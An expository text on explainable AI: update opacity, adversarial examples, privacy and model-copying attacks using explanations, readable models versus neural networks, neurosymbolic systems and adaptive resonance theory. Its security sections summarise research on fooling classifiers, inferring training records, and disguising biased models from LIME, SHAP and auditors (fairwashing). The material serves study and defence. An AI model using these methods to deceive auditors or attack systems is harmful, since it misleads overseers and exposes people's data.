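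Ferrario and Hatherley call this kind of problem update opacity. It occurs when even expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output for the same case than the previous version did. They are mainly concerned with users who have learned a system's tendencies. For example, a loan officer may know from experience that the software rates self-employed applicants too harshly, and keep correcting for this after an update has fixed it.

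Overall performance figures may not show such a change. If an update corrects 30 old mistakes among 1,000 applicants and introduces 30 new ones, accuracy stays the same even though the bank has changed its decision for 60 people.

The AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that alters the system's purpose, or one that the developer had not planned and that affects compliance with the Act. Changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count. A bank's supplier could therefore get approval for monthly retraining within stated limits, without a new assessment each month. This is sensible, since a model that never changed would become less accurate as the economy changed. But an update within the limits can still matter to users.

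An example from Ferrario and Hatherley shows how much accuracy can change within such limits. They divide accuracy into three levels, with boundaries at 68 and 90 per cent, so that small fluctuations do not trigger constant reassessments. A system's accuracy could fall from 97 to 91 per cent, tripling its errors, and still be in the top level. They therefore add lower thresholds for telling users about a change. They reject the simpler policy of announcing every update, because a doctor or loan officer with dozens of notices to read would soon ignore them all.

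They also describe several ways information about an update can fail to reach the people who need it. The developer may not have recorded it, it may be in technical documents that a loan officer never sees, or she may receive it in a form she cannot use, such as an accurate statement that overnight retraining changed the network's weights.

For the woman who repaid her debts, the bank could run her March and June applications through both versions of the model. If the old version would have accepted her in June, the update caused the second refusal, and the bank could decide whether to honour what it had told her. Nobody needs to understand the network to make this comparison, but the bank needs to have kept the old version.

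## Does explaining a system make it more secure or less?

Explanations can make a system less secure, because they reveal more about a model than its decisions do, and some of the people who read them are attackers. A bank that keeps old versions of its model so that it can explain past refusals also has more for a thief to steal. But explanations can also help developers find a weakness before an attacker does.

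A secure AI system should resist adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to fool a model. It should protect its training data, so that nobody can work out whose records the model learned from or what those records contained. It should also be hard to copy, because a competitor could use a copy without paying to develop it, and an attacker could test attacks on it in private.

### Why small changes can mislead a network

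Suppose a single unit, like the one that scored the loan applicant, classifies a scan of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one healthy patient the weighted sum is z = −0.7, which gives a probability of disease of 0.33. An attacker now changes every pixel by 4/255, or about 0.0157, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. All the changes push z in the same direction:

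change in z = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0157 ≈ 1.57

The sum rises to 0.87 and the probability of disease to 0.70, although the scan looks much the same. If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and z would typically have moved by only about 0.016.

A deep network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum when its input changes very slightly, so the same thing can happen. Networks with very different designs are vulnerable too, including Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier from Grossberg's adaptive resonance family. Average accuracy does not reveal the problem, because ordinary test scans almost never contain the specific combination of changes that causes it.

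Researchers therefore measure resistance to attack separately. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports each classifier's accuracy on 1,000 ordinary photographs and on the same photographs under two standard attacks that change no pixel by more than 4/255. A good score is little evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe attacks that alter a single pixel, misspell words in a text, or use a solid object that a network misclassifies from several angles.

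The usual defence is to train the network on attacked images as well as ordinary ones, but this lowers its accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), even the ten most resistant models on each of its benchmarks were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the median model without such training. A hospital whose scans never leave its own network might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, while a bank that accepts documents from strangers has more reason to choose a resistant one.

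### Can explanations expose an attack?

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers expect explanation methods to reveal both abnormal data and defects in the model. If a network's explanation maps usually highlight the lesion in a breast scan, for example, a map that highlights scattered patches of background is a reason to look at the scan again. The case for using explanations to find defects is stronger. Once LIME had exposed the online-post classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", for instance, developers could remove the word before an attacker used it to change the classifier's answers.

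An odd explanation can reveal a manipulated input only if the attacker hasn't disguised the explanation too. Baniecki and Biecek describe "full disguise" attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden pattern in an input changes the model's answer but leaves the explanation looking normal. Other attacks change the explanation and leave the answer alone. In one example, the attacker controlled the explanation map produced by guided backpropagation, but an average of the maps from three other methods was less affected. An attacker who expected this defense could presumably target the average instead.

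Explanations can also make an attack more persuasive. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) discusses the case of a doctor who has misread a scan that the network reads correctly. An attacker could alter the scan so that the network agrees with the doctor, and a plausible explanation would then make her more confident in her misreading.

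The same information can help both defenders and attackers. Tang and colleagues prove that a plain gradient explanation lies along the same line as one of the simplest adversarial changes. In the example of the scan, the list of weights explains the unit's answer and also shows an attacker which pixels to brighten. Tang and colleagues also trained networks to give steadier explanations. On small pictures of clothing, under the strongest manipulation they tried, the pixel rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for an earlier defence. Vadillo and colleagues cite several findings that attack-resistant networks are easier to interpret. In those studies the training produced both benefits, so the findings do not show that adding an explanation to an ordinary network protects it.

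### Whose records did the model learn from?

Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train a model for an addiction clinic can infer that the person was probably a patient there. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether a model's explanations reveal which records it was trained on. Half of the records they gave an attacker came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

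The attack uses the fact that training pushes a network towards confident answers on the records it learns from. For the single unit with output p, the gradient for an input with weight w is

w × p × (1 − p)

The gradient is about 0.25w when p is 0.55 but about 0.01w when p is 0.99. The explanation is therefore close to zero when the network is confident, and an explanation that small suggests that the record was in the training data.

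Attackers could use gradient explanations to tell whether a record had been in the training data of models trained on shopping histories and on Texas hospital stays. Both models had largely memorized their training data. The hospital model was right about 98 per cent of the records it had trained on and 52 per cent of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on a census model that was 85 per cent accurate on both training and new records, where there was little memorization to detect. It also failed on photographs, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next. An attacker who already knew the correct label and the model's error on each record learned nothing extra from the explanation.

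Attacks using LIME did no better than chance either, though Shokri and colleagues ran them only on a small scale. They point out that LIME queries the model about artificial records unlike its training data, so it may appear safe because its explanations are unfaithful to the model. Later work makes even that safety doubtful. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations, including one on photographs that worked with seven explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. It picked out 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training images while wrongly picking only 0.1 per cent of the others. At a rate of 3 per cent, an attacker who tested 10,000 training images and 10,000 others would pick 300 correctly and 10 wrongly, so about 97 per cent of the picks would be right. The attack's average accuracy alone could obscure how exposed those 300 images are. Some of this success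 came from a better attack rather than from the explanations, since a version without explanations also improved on older methods.

Explanations that show similar past cases carry a more obvious risk, because they consist of training records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset from such explanations when the records had many features. Records from minorities were at particular risk, since unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. Yet similar examples are also the kind of explanation that has helped people judge an AI system's advice.

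An explanation can also expose the person it was written for, even if her record was never in the training data. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is

SHAP value = weight × (her value − average value)

If the weight on income is 1.0, the average income is 0.4 and an applicant's letter gives income a SHAP value of 0.2, her income must be 0.6. Oksuz and colleagues describe researchers who recovered private inputs from SHAP values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, though only approximately for complex models. A letter that lists SHAP values therefore needs the same protection as the application form.

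### Copying a model from its explanations

If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how far this extends to neural networks by training copies of several image classifiers, using either the originals' answers alone or their answers with gradients.

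| Original model | With gradients | With answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 query | 784 to 1,000 queries |
| Convolutional network, digits, to 95% accuracy | 10 queries | 1,000 queries |
| Larger networks, color photographs, to 75% accuracy | About a tenth as many | Baseline |

They also proved that for a network with one hidden layer, under certain assumptions about its weights, the number of gradient queries needed does not depend on the number of inputs. The saving was smaller for larger networks, and an attack can still need a huge number of queries. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, gradients cut the queries needed for 81 per cent accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which a bank would still notice if each query were a loan application.

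Few banks would send customers gradients, but counterfactual explanations also reveal information about the model. "You would have been accepted with 2,000 dollars less debt" identifies a point near the boundary between acceptance and refusal. In another of the reviewed studies, about 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with a model of census incomes 93 per cent of the time. If a bank let people submit hypothetical applications online, someone could submit that many in an afternoon.

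A readable model is even easier to copy. A bank that publishes its scorecard, for example, has disclosed the model itself. This counts against the AI researcher Asim Roy's claim that symbolic explainability protects a system against attack.

### Innocent explanations for a biased model

The bank may also be the one cheating, by hiding how its system makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, and hid this from both explanation methods. LIME and SHAP rely on altered records, many of which look unlike any real case. The classifiers used race or gender on real records but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial.

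The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise removed the biased feature from first place in the explanation.

| Data | What the classifier really used | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| US communities and crime | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers disguised against LIME made exactly the same decisions on real records as the openly biased ones. Those disguised against SHAP matched the openly biased ones in 75 to 91 per cent of cases. A disguise built for LIME did not work on SHAP, so an auditor gains something by using both, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this trick. But the disguise works only on artificial records, so an auditor can avoid it by counting the real decisions. A simple count would have exposed the COMPAS classifier, which rated nearly every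 black defendant high-risk and hardly any white ones.

A dishonest company could instead leave its model unchanged and show the auditor a fairer substitute. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, started with a model that predicted high incomes 13 percentage points more often for men than for women. They searched for short lists of IF-THEN rules that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For every rejected woman they examined, they found rules that reached the same answer and showed no measurable gap among people similar to her.

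A substitute model can agree with the original on nearly all decisions and still hide much of its bias. Suppose a bank's model approves 400 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A substitute that approves 75 more women but otherwise makes the same decisions narrows the gap to 5.5 points, yet agrees with the model on 96 per cent of applicants. An auditor who examined the 75 disagreements would see that they all involved women.

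*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger study, which produced substitutes less than half as unfair as the original models on four datasets. The substitutes matched more than 81 per cent of the models' decisions on COMPAS and more than 90 per cent on the other datasets. They agreed about as well with the models' decisions on new people, and even with other models, so a sudden drop in agreement would not expose the company. The paper suggests that auditors measure how much unfairness varies among all substitutes that imitate the model equally well. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points, a substitute with 5 points of unfairness is weak evidence that the model itself is fair.

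### Defences and their limits

Each defence protects something different. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this limits what explanations can reveal about the training records, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model or working out a customer's income from her letter. It can also make predictions and explanations worse.

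Other defences alter the explanation before anyone sees it. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and clipped, masked or added noise to their output. This reduced leakage about whether a record was in the training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it applies only to this kind of leakage. In a different study, which looked at model copying, a simple alteration of explanations changed the accuracy of the copied models by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

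Withholding explanations is not a complete defence either, because an attacker can build approximate ones from the model's answers. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what the explanation adds:

added leakage = attack's success with the explanation − same attack's success without it

If an attacker can already identify 60 per cent of training records from the model's answers, and explanations raise this to 61 per cent, the bank should fix the model before worrying about the explanations in its letters.

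### What should the bank disclose, and to whom?

Vadillo and colleagues observe that a loan customer, a developer and an analyst looking for bias need different explanations. A bank can therefore limit the risk by giving each of them only the explanation they need.

| Reader | Receives | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The model, its past versions, real decisions and repayment records | Theft of everything at once; a doctored model or explanation | Secure access; the regulator picks the cases and reruns them |
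| Refused customer | Her data, the main reasons, one tested counterfactual, a way to contest | Exposure of her finances; copying through repeated queries | Identity checks; rounded figures; limits on trial applications |
| Public | Purpose, types of data, error and approval rates by group, results of attack tests | Identification of people in small groups; gaming | Merged small groups; no weights or individual explanations |

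The regulator should calculate approval and error rates from the decision log, not from explanations the bank has prepared. It can also rerun a sample of past applications to check that the model it received is the one the bank used. Examining the model on the bank's computers would reduce the risk of theft, but would give a dishonest bank more chances to interfere.

Suppose the bank would have accepted the customer if her debts had been 1,830 dollars lower. The exact figure would help someone copy the model, so the bank can tell her "2,000 dollars lower" instead, after checking that the model would accept her if her debts were that much lower. The letter is still true, and she knows what to do. The bank cannot make it much vaguer in Europe, where she is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It should leave out the records of similar borrowers, even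 if they would be helpful, because those people have not agreed to appear in her letter.

If a bank publishes the types of data its lending model uses, some applicants may change their behaviour. The bank gains if they repay their debts. If a broker finds that splitting one debt into two turns a refusal into an acceptance, the model has a fault, and secrecy would only have delayed its discovery. The bank has a better reason not to publish a simplified copy of the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite evidence that such a copy can reveal more about the training records than the original does, and the bank could not withdraw the copy once people had downloaded it.

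## Are rule-based and other readable models as good as neural networks?

A bank that uses a scorecard does not need a simplified copy of its model, or have to worry about whether LIME or SHAP is faithful, because people can read the original. People usually choose neural networks anyway because they are supposed to make fewer mistakes. Gunning and Aha's account of DARPA's explainable AI programme illustrates this belief with a graph of performance against explainability. Neural networks have the best performance and the worst explainability, and decision trees are the reverse.

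But they call the graph "notional" themselves, and no experiment produced it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the graph's axes have no scale. She also asks which algorithms anyone would compare to draw it, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

### Rudin's case for readable models

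Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a borrower's income and missed payments, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. Its most accurate models were sparse, meaning that they used few features.

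Her other arguments concern what happens after a model goes into use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Many of these errors would not change the score, but a defendant has little chance of finding one that did. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and allow for it.

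She argues that black boxes remain common mainly because companies can charge for a secret model but not easily for three rules that anyone can copy, and because good readable models take more skill and computing time to build. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only make organizations report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. It would be easier to enforce, but a company could comply by building a readable model badly. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting outsiders try to build a better one with the same data.

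### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list, a series of IF-THEN statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first that applies. This one predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

- IF the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- ELSE IF the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
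- ELSE IF the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS finds the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) sets λ to 0.005, so an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical bounds to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

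In tests on ten different portions of the data, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Both results varied by nearly 2 points from one portion to another, so they were about equally accurate. Like COMPAS, the rule lists had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones, so being readable did not make them fair by that measure. But readers can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

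This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS from questionnaires, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. But she also cites other studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning. Perhaps no model, however complex, can predict arrests much better than this from age and criminal record.

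Scoring systems are nearly as simple. In another of Rudin's examples, which predicts arrest within three years of release, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. The risks it assigns follow the same curve as the single neural unit that scored the loan applicant:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 1)))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, and no points from the other lines, scores 2 and has a risk of 73 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 27 per cent.

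### The asthma patients

Scorecards can be crude, because every applicant above a threshold gets the same points. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the formula as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the total. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts a probability into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A doctor can plot each curve and compare it with her medical knowledge. The explainable boosting machine, a popular version, builds the curves from many small decision trees. Some models also add terms for pairs of inputs.

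*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes one such model, which used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could prioritize those at greatest risk. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, although asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had received such aggressive care that they survived more often than other patients. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care.

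Suppose a patient's predicted log odds of dying are −2.2 without asthma, a risk of about 10 per cent, and the model's asthma term is −0.5. With asthma, her predicted log odds fall to −2.7, a risk of about 6 per cent. A hospital that admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 8 per cent would send her home, and she would lose the care that had protected earlier patients with asthma.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients with asthma had also received aggressive care. A neural network could have learned the same pattern with nothing in its weights to alert anyone, but the additive model showed it as a single term with the wrong sign. Recognizing the error still required medical knowledge, and the apartment experiments showed that people can miss a readable model's mistakes. But a doctor reviewing a few dozen curves before a model goes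 into use is better placed to catch mistakes than a member of the public estimating one price after another.

Correcting the model is harder than noticing the problem. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input that records whether a patient received the intensive treatment, which would probably change the sign of the asthma term. This works only if the hospital recorded who received that treatment. The hospital would also have to predict each new patient's risk without that treatment, since nobody has yet decided how to treat her.

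Additive models can become unreadable too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in common versions are too irregular in shape for anyone to check against expert knowledge. Koike restricts each term to a simple hill or valley, and on six datasets the restricted models came close to the accuracy of the irregular ones. Accuracy also depended on how many terms a person would have to inspect, so even among readable models there is a trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection.

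The same limit applies to a claim by Paulo Lisboa, whose talk appears in the programme of a panel at IJCNN (2023), a conference on neural networks. Lisboa says that for tabular data, any black-box classifier can be rewritten as a sum of functions of fewer variables. For two inputs the sum is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs and more than a million terms in all. The full sum would be exact but useless to a reader, so the method helps only when nearly all of the sum comes from a few terms that each involve few inputs.

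### How large is the gap now?

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On six of the datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree beat an ordinary neural network or came within 0.03 of it. On the seventh, the better of the two scored 0.448 and the network scored 0.632.

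Boosted decision trees, another black-box method, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, beat the neural network on six datasets and led the better simple model by 0.015 to 0.19. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data and that additive models remain competitive, especially when data are scarce.

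XNNTab is a neural network made readable with a sparse autoencoder, the tool researchers use to find features in language models. It came within 0.02 of boosted trees on six of seven datasets and within 0.07 on the seventh. This is impressive if the descriptions of its features are accurate, but a reader has to trust that they are, which she does not have to do with a scorecard.

A bank cannot easily tell beforehand how large the accuracy gap will be on its own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. The study compared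 readable methods only with one another, but its result supports Rudin's weaker proposal, since a bank has to try several to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. Even a small loss can matter, because one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions in 100,000 applications.

The gap could also widen. According to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), transformers trained in advance to make predictions from new tables now perform best on small tables of data. They are the same kind of network used in language models, and they are poorly suited to readable modelling.

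For images and language, there is a clear trade-off between readability and performance. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule such as "IF pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6 THEN malignant" would be easy to read but useless for diagnosis. A useful readable model would need inputs such as "irregular border", and a computer needs something like a neural network to find those in a scan. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. In language, researchers spent decades writing rules by hand, but no rule-based system comes close to what a large language model can do.

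### Joining networks to rules

A neurosymbolic system combines the two approaches. Typically a neural network recognizes things in the input, and explicit rules work out what follows from them. Suppose the network in a car puts the probability of a red light at 0.7 and of a pedestrian at 0.2, and a rule tells the car to stop for either. If the two are independent, the probability that the car should stop is

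1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76

Anyone can follow this calculation, but it does not explain where the 0.7 came from. The explanation is faithful to the symbolic part of the system but does not cover the neural part. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues deliberately accept this division in *Explaining Explaining*. They built a simulated drone and ground vehicle that search a flat for a man's lost keys. A screen shows in words how each robot interprets the request and why it asks where he last saw the keys. Machine learning controls the robots' movements, and the screen leaves those out, on the grounds that nobody needs to know how a robot keeps its balance. This is reasonable for balance but less so for recognizing objects, because if a robot mistook a bottle opener for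 the keys, its explanation for stopping the search would be logical but based on that mistake.

The symbols may not mean what people think, either. Marra and colleagues describe a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its developers train it only on whether it should have stopped, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The car's decisions would all be correct and its explanations would look sensible. The danger would appear only if someone reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. Developers can reduce the risk by also training the network on human labels for "red light" and "pedestrian", but that takes a lot of labelling, which neurosymbolic methods are often meant to avoid.

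Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, argues that neurosymbolic AI can remedy deep learning's lack of fairness, reliability and safety. He proposes a cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about what it has learned, and put the corrected knowledge back into the network before training it further. In one case study, researchers extracted rules from a network that predicts problem gambling and used them to look for indirect gender bias.

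Garcez's article, an opinion piece, leaves two difficulties with the proposal unresolved. The extracted rules are a post-hoc explanation, so someone must check that they match the network. Developers who want to impose fairness as a logical requirement must also first choose among fairness measures that usually cannot all be satisfied together.

His claim about safety is better supported. Developers can add a "shield", a program that rejects any action by the network that breaks a stated rule. For the chemotherapy system dose-AI, the rule might set a maximum dose for the patient's weight. As long as the weight and the limit are correct, the shield blocks every excessive dose, whatever the network outputs. Penalizing excessive doses during training would only make them less likely. But the shield would allow a dose that was far too small, unless its rules also set a minimum.

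There is little research on the wider claims. Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed the literature on neurosymbolic AI and found that researchers had concentrated on learning and inference, leaving significant gaps in explainability and trustworthiness. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) finds many claims that such systems are trustworthy but no full test of those claims, and notes that researchers have measured interpretability more than other aspects. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, advises caution even about interpretability.

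### Do symbolic parts protect against attack?

DARPA illustrated explainable AI with a system that identifies a cat by its fur, whiskers and claws. Asim Roy says in the title of a talk for the same IJCNN panel that this kind of explainability "provides natural protection from adversarial attacks". This is plausible because an attacker needs to change only one answer to make a network misclassify a cat, but has to hide several parts from a system that checks for them. If an attack fooled each of three part detectors half the time, and the failures were independent, it would fool all three only one time in eight.

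The detectors are unlikely to be independent, though. They are neural networks, which are usually vulnerable to small coordinated changes, and the attacker can choose changes that affect all of them at once. Fuzzy ARTMAP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though people can read its categories as rules, so readability alone does not protect a model.

The closest test of Roy's idea is ROCK, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues built without reference to his model and described in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022). ROCK divides an image into parts, scores them against human knowledge of how each object's parts fit together, and chooses the object with the best score. It resisted several kinds of attack better than ordinary networks did.

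*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) gives two reasons to discount this result. Researchers had tested such models only on small datasets of objects with clear parts, and ROCK's scoring includes a step with no gradient. Many attacks use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. If a step blocks the gradient, these attacks fail even when a damaging change exists, but an attacker who searches for that change another way may succeed. Roy's claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some early support, but it would need testing against attackers who know how the system works.

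*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) uses rules about the shape and colour of traffic signs as penalties during training. Training would penalise the network for accepting a sign that breaks the rules, but nothing would stop the finished network from accepting one on the road.

### When a checker replaces the explanation

A symbolic program can also check an opaque model's output without being part of the model. The clearest examples are in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, written by their models, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

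It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are sums of a huge number of products, more than two quintillion for a table of 20 rows. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n table grows at least as fast as

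e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. A polynomial such as n¹⁰⁰ equals e^(100 × ln n). Since (ln n)^(4/3) grows faster than ln n, the bound eventually exceeds any polynomial, however large its power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's version is about 73,000 lines long. Lean checks the proof without using any information about the model that wrote it, so the proof would be just as good if Claude had first failed at a thousand other problems. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses Valiant's conjecture, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions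 to do that.

A bank cannot get the same assurance about a loan, because no axioms determine whether an applicant will repay. A program can confirm that a refusal follows the bank's rules, but not that the refusal is correct.

Some mathematicians think correctness is not enough in mathematics. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration against treating famous problems as a benchmark for AI. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solutions a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

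A case from the following month illustrates their worry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but she could not read the paper without help from AI. A formal proof sets out every step, much as a list of weights describes every part of a network, but an expert can still fail to understand either one.

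Lean's check of the proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that there is no fast way to compute the permanent. But researchers who hope to adapt the proof to P ≠ NP, a more famous problem that Valiant's was considered an easier first step toward, need to know which idea made the proof work.

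## How does adaptive resonance theory work, and why is it called explainable and reliable?

Some neural networks store what they learn in a form that people can translate into rules. Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 and developed it with Gail Carpenter and others. ART is both a theory of how brains learn to recognize things and a family of neural networks for sorting data. Grossberg presents these networks as a remedy for what he sees as deep learning's two basic faults.

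### Two charges against deep learning

Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, wrote that deep learning's classifications "are not explainable and thus cannot be used with confidence". He also called deep learning unreliable because an unpredictable part of a network's memory can collapse while it is learning something new. In July 2025, he repeated both criticisms in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (Grossberg, 2025), calling deep learning untrustworthy because it is not explainable and unreliable because it can forget catastrophically. He wrote that ART is trustworthy because it is explainable, and reliable because it stabilizes its own memories.

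Grossberg uses "explainable" and "reliable" more narrowly than most people do. By "reliable" he means that memory is stable, and he infers trustworthiness from explainability alone. But the three rules that predict arrests in Florida are fully explainable and wrong about a third of the time. He comes closer to the ordinary sense of "reliable" when he adds that nobody knows whether a deep network will be right about related data. But a bank can investigate that by testing the network on such data, whether or not anyone can explain the network.

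His account of why networks forget is more persuasive. In a network trained by backpropagation, every input passes through the same weights. Training the car-loan network on mortgages therefore changes the weights it uses for car loans, and the basic method does nothing to protect what it learned about them. Training also has to proceed in small steps, because a network that eliminated its whole error on each new case could overwrite much of what it had learned from the others.

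Researchers have proposed many remedies, including a 2017 method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues that estimates which weights matter most for an old task and slows down changes to them. Grossberg objects that this method requires access to many past cases at once, and that someone must set the importance of the old task relative to the new one. He compares such remedies to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to make an Earth-centred model fit the planets' movements. This criticism of their design is not evidence that they fail, and he accepts that they may partly work. A bank that has kept its records can also retrain the network on old and new loans together, although this takes longer.

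Grossberg also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said of backpropagation in 2017, "throw it all away and start over". Hinton doubted that the brain learns this way, which is a separate question from whether people should rely on systems trained with it. Grossberg's 2025 article also criticises large language models, citing a study in which they scored below 5 per cent on that year's USA Math Olympiad. That evidence is out of date because language models have since become far better at mathematics, but they are still opaque.

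### The learning cycle

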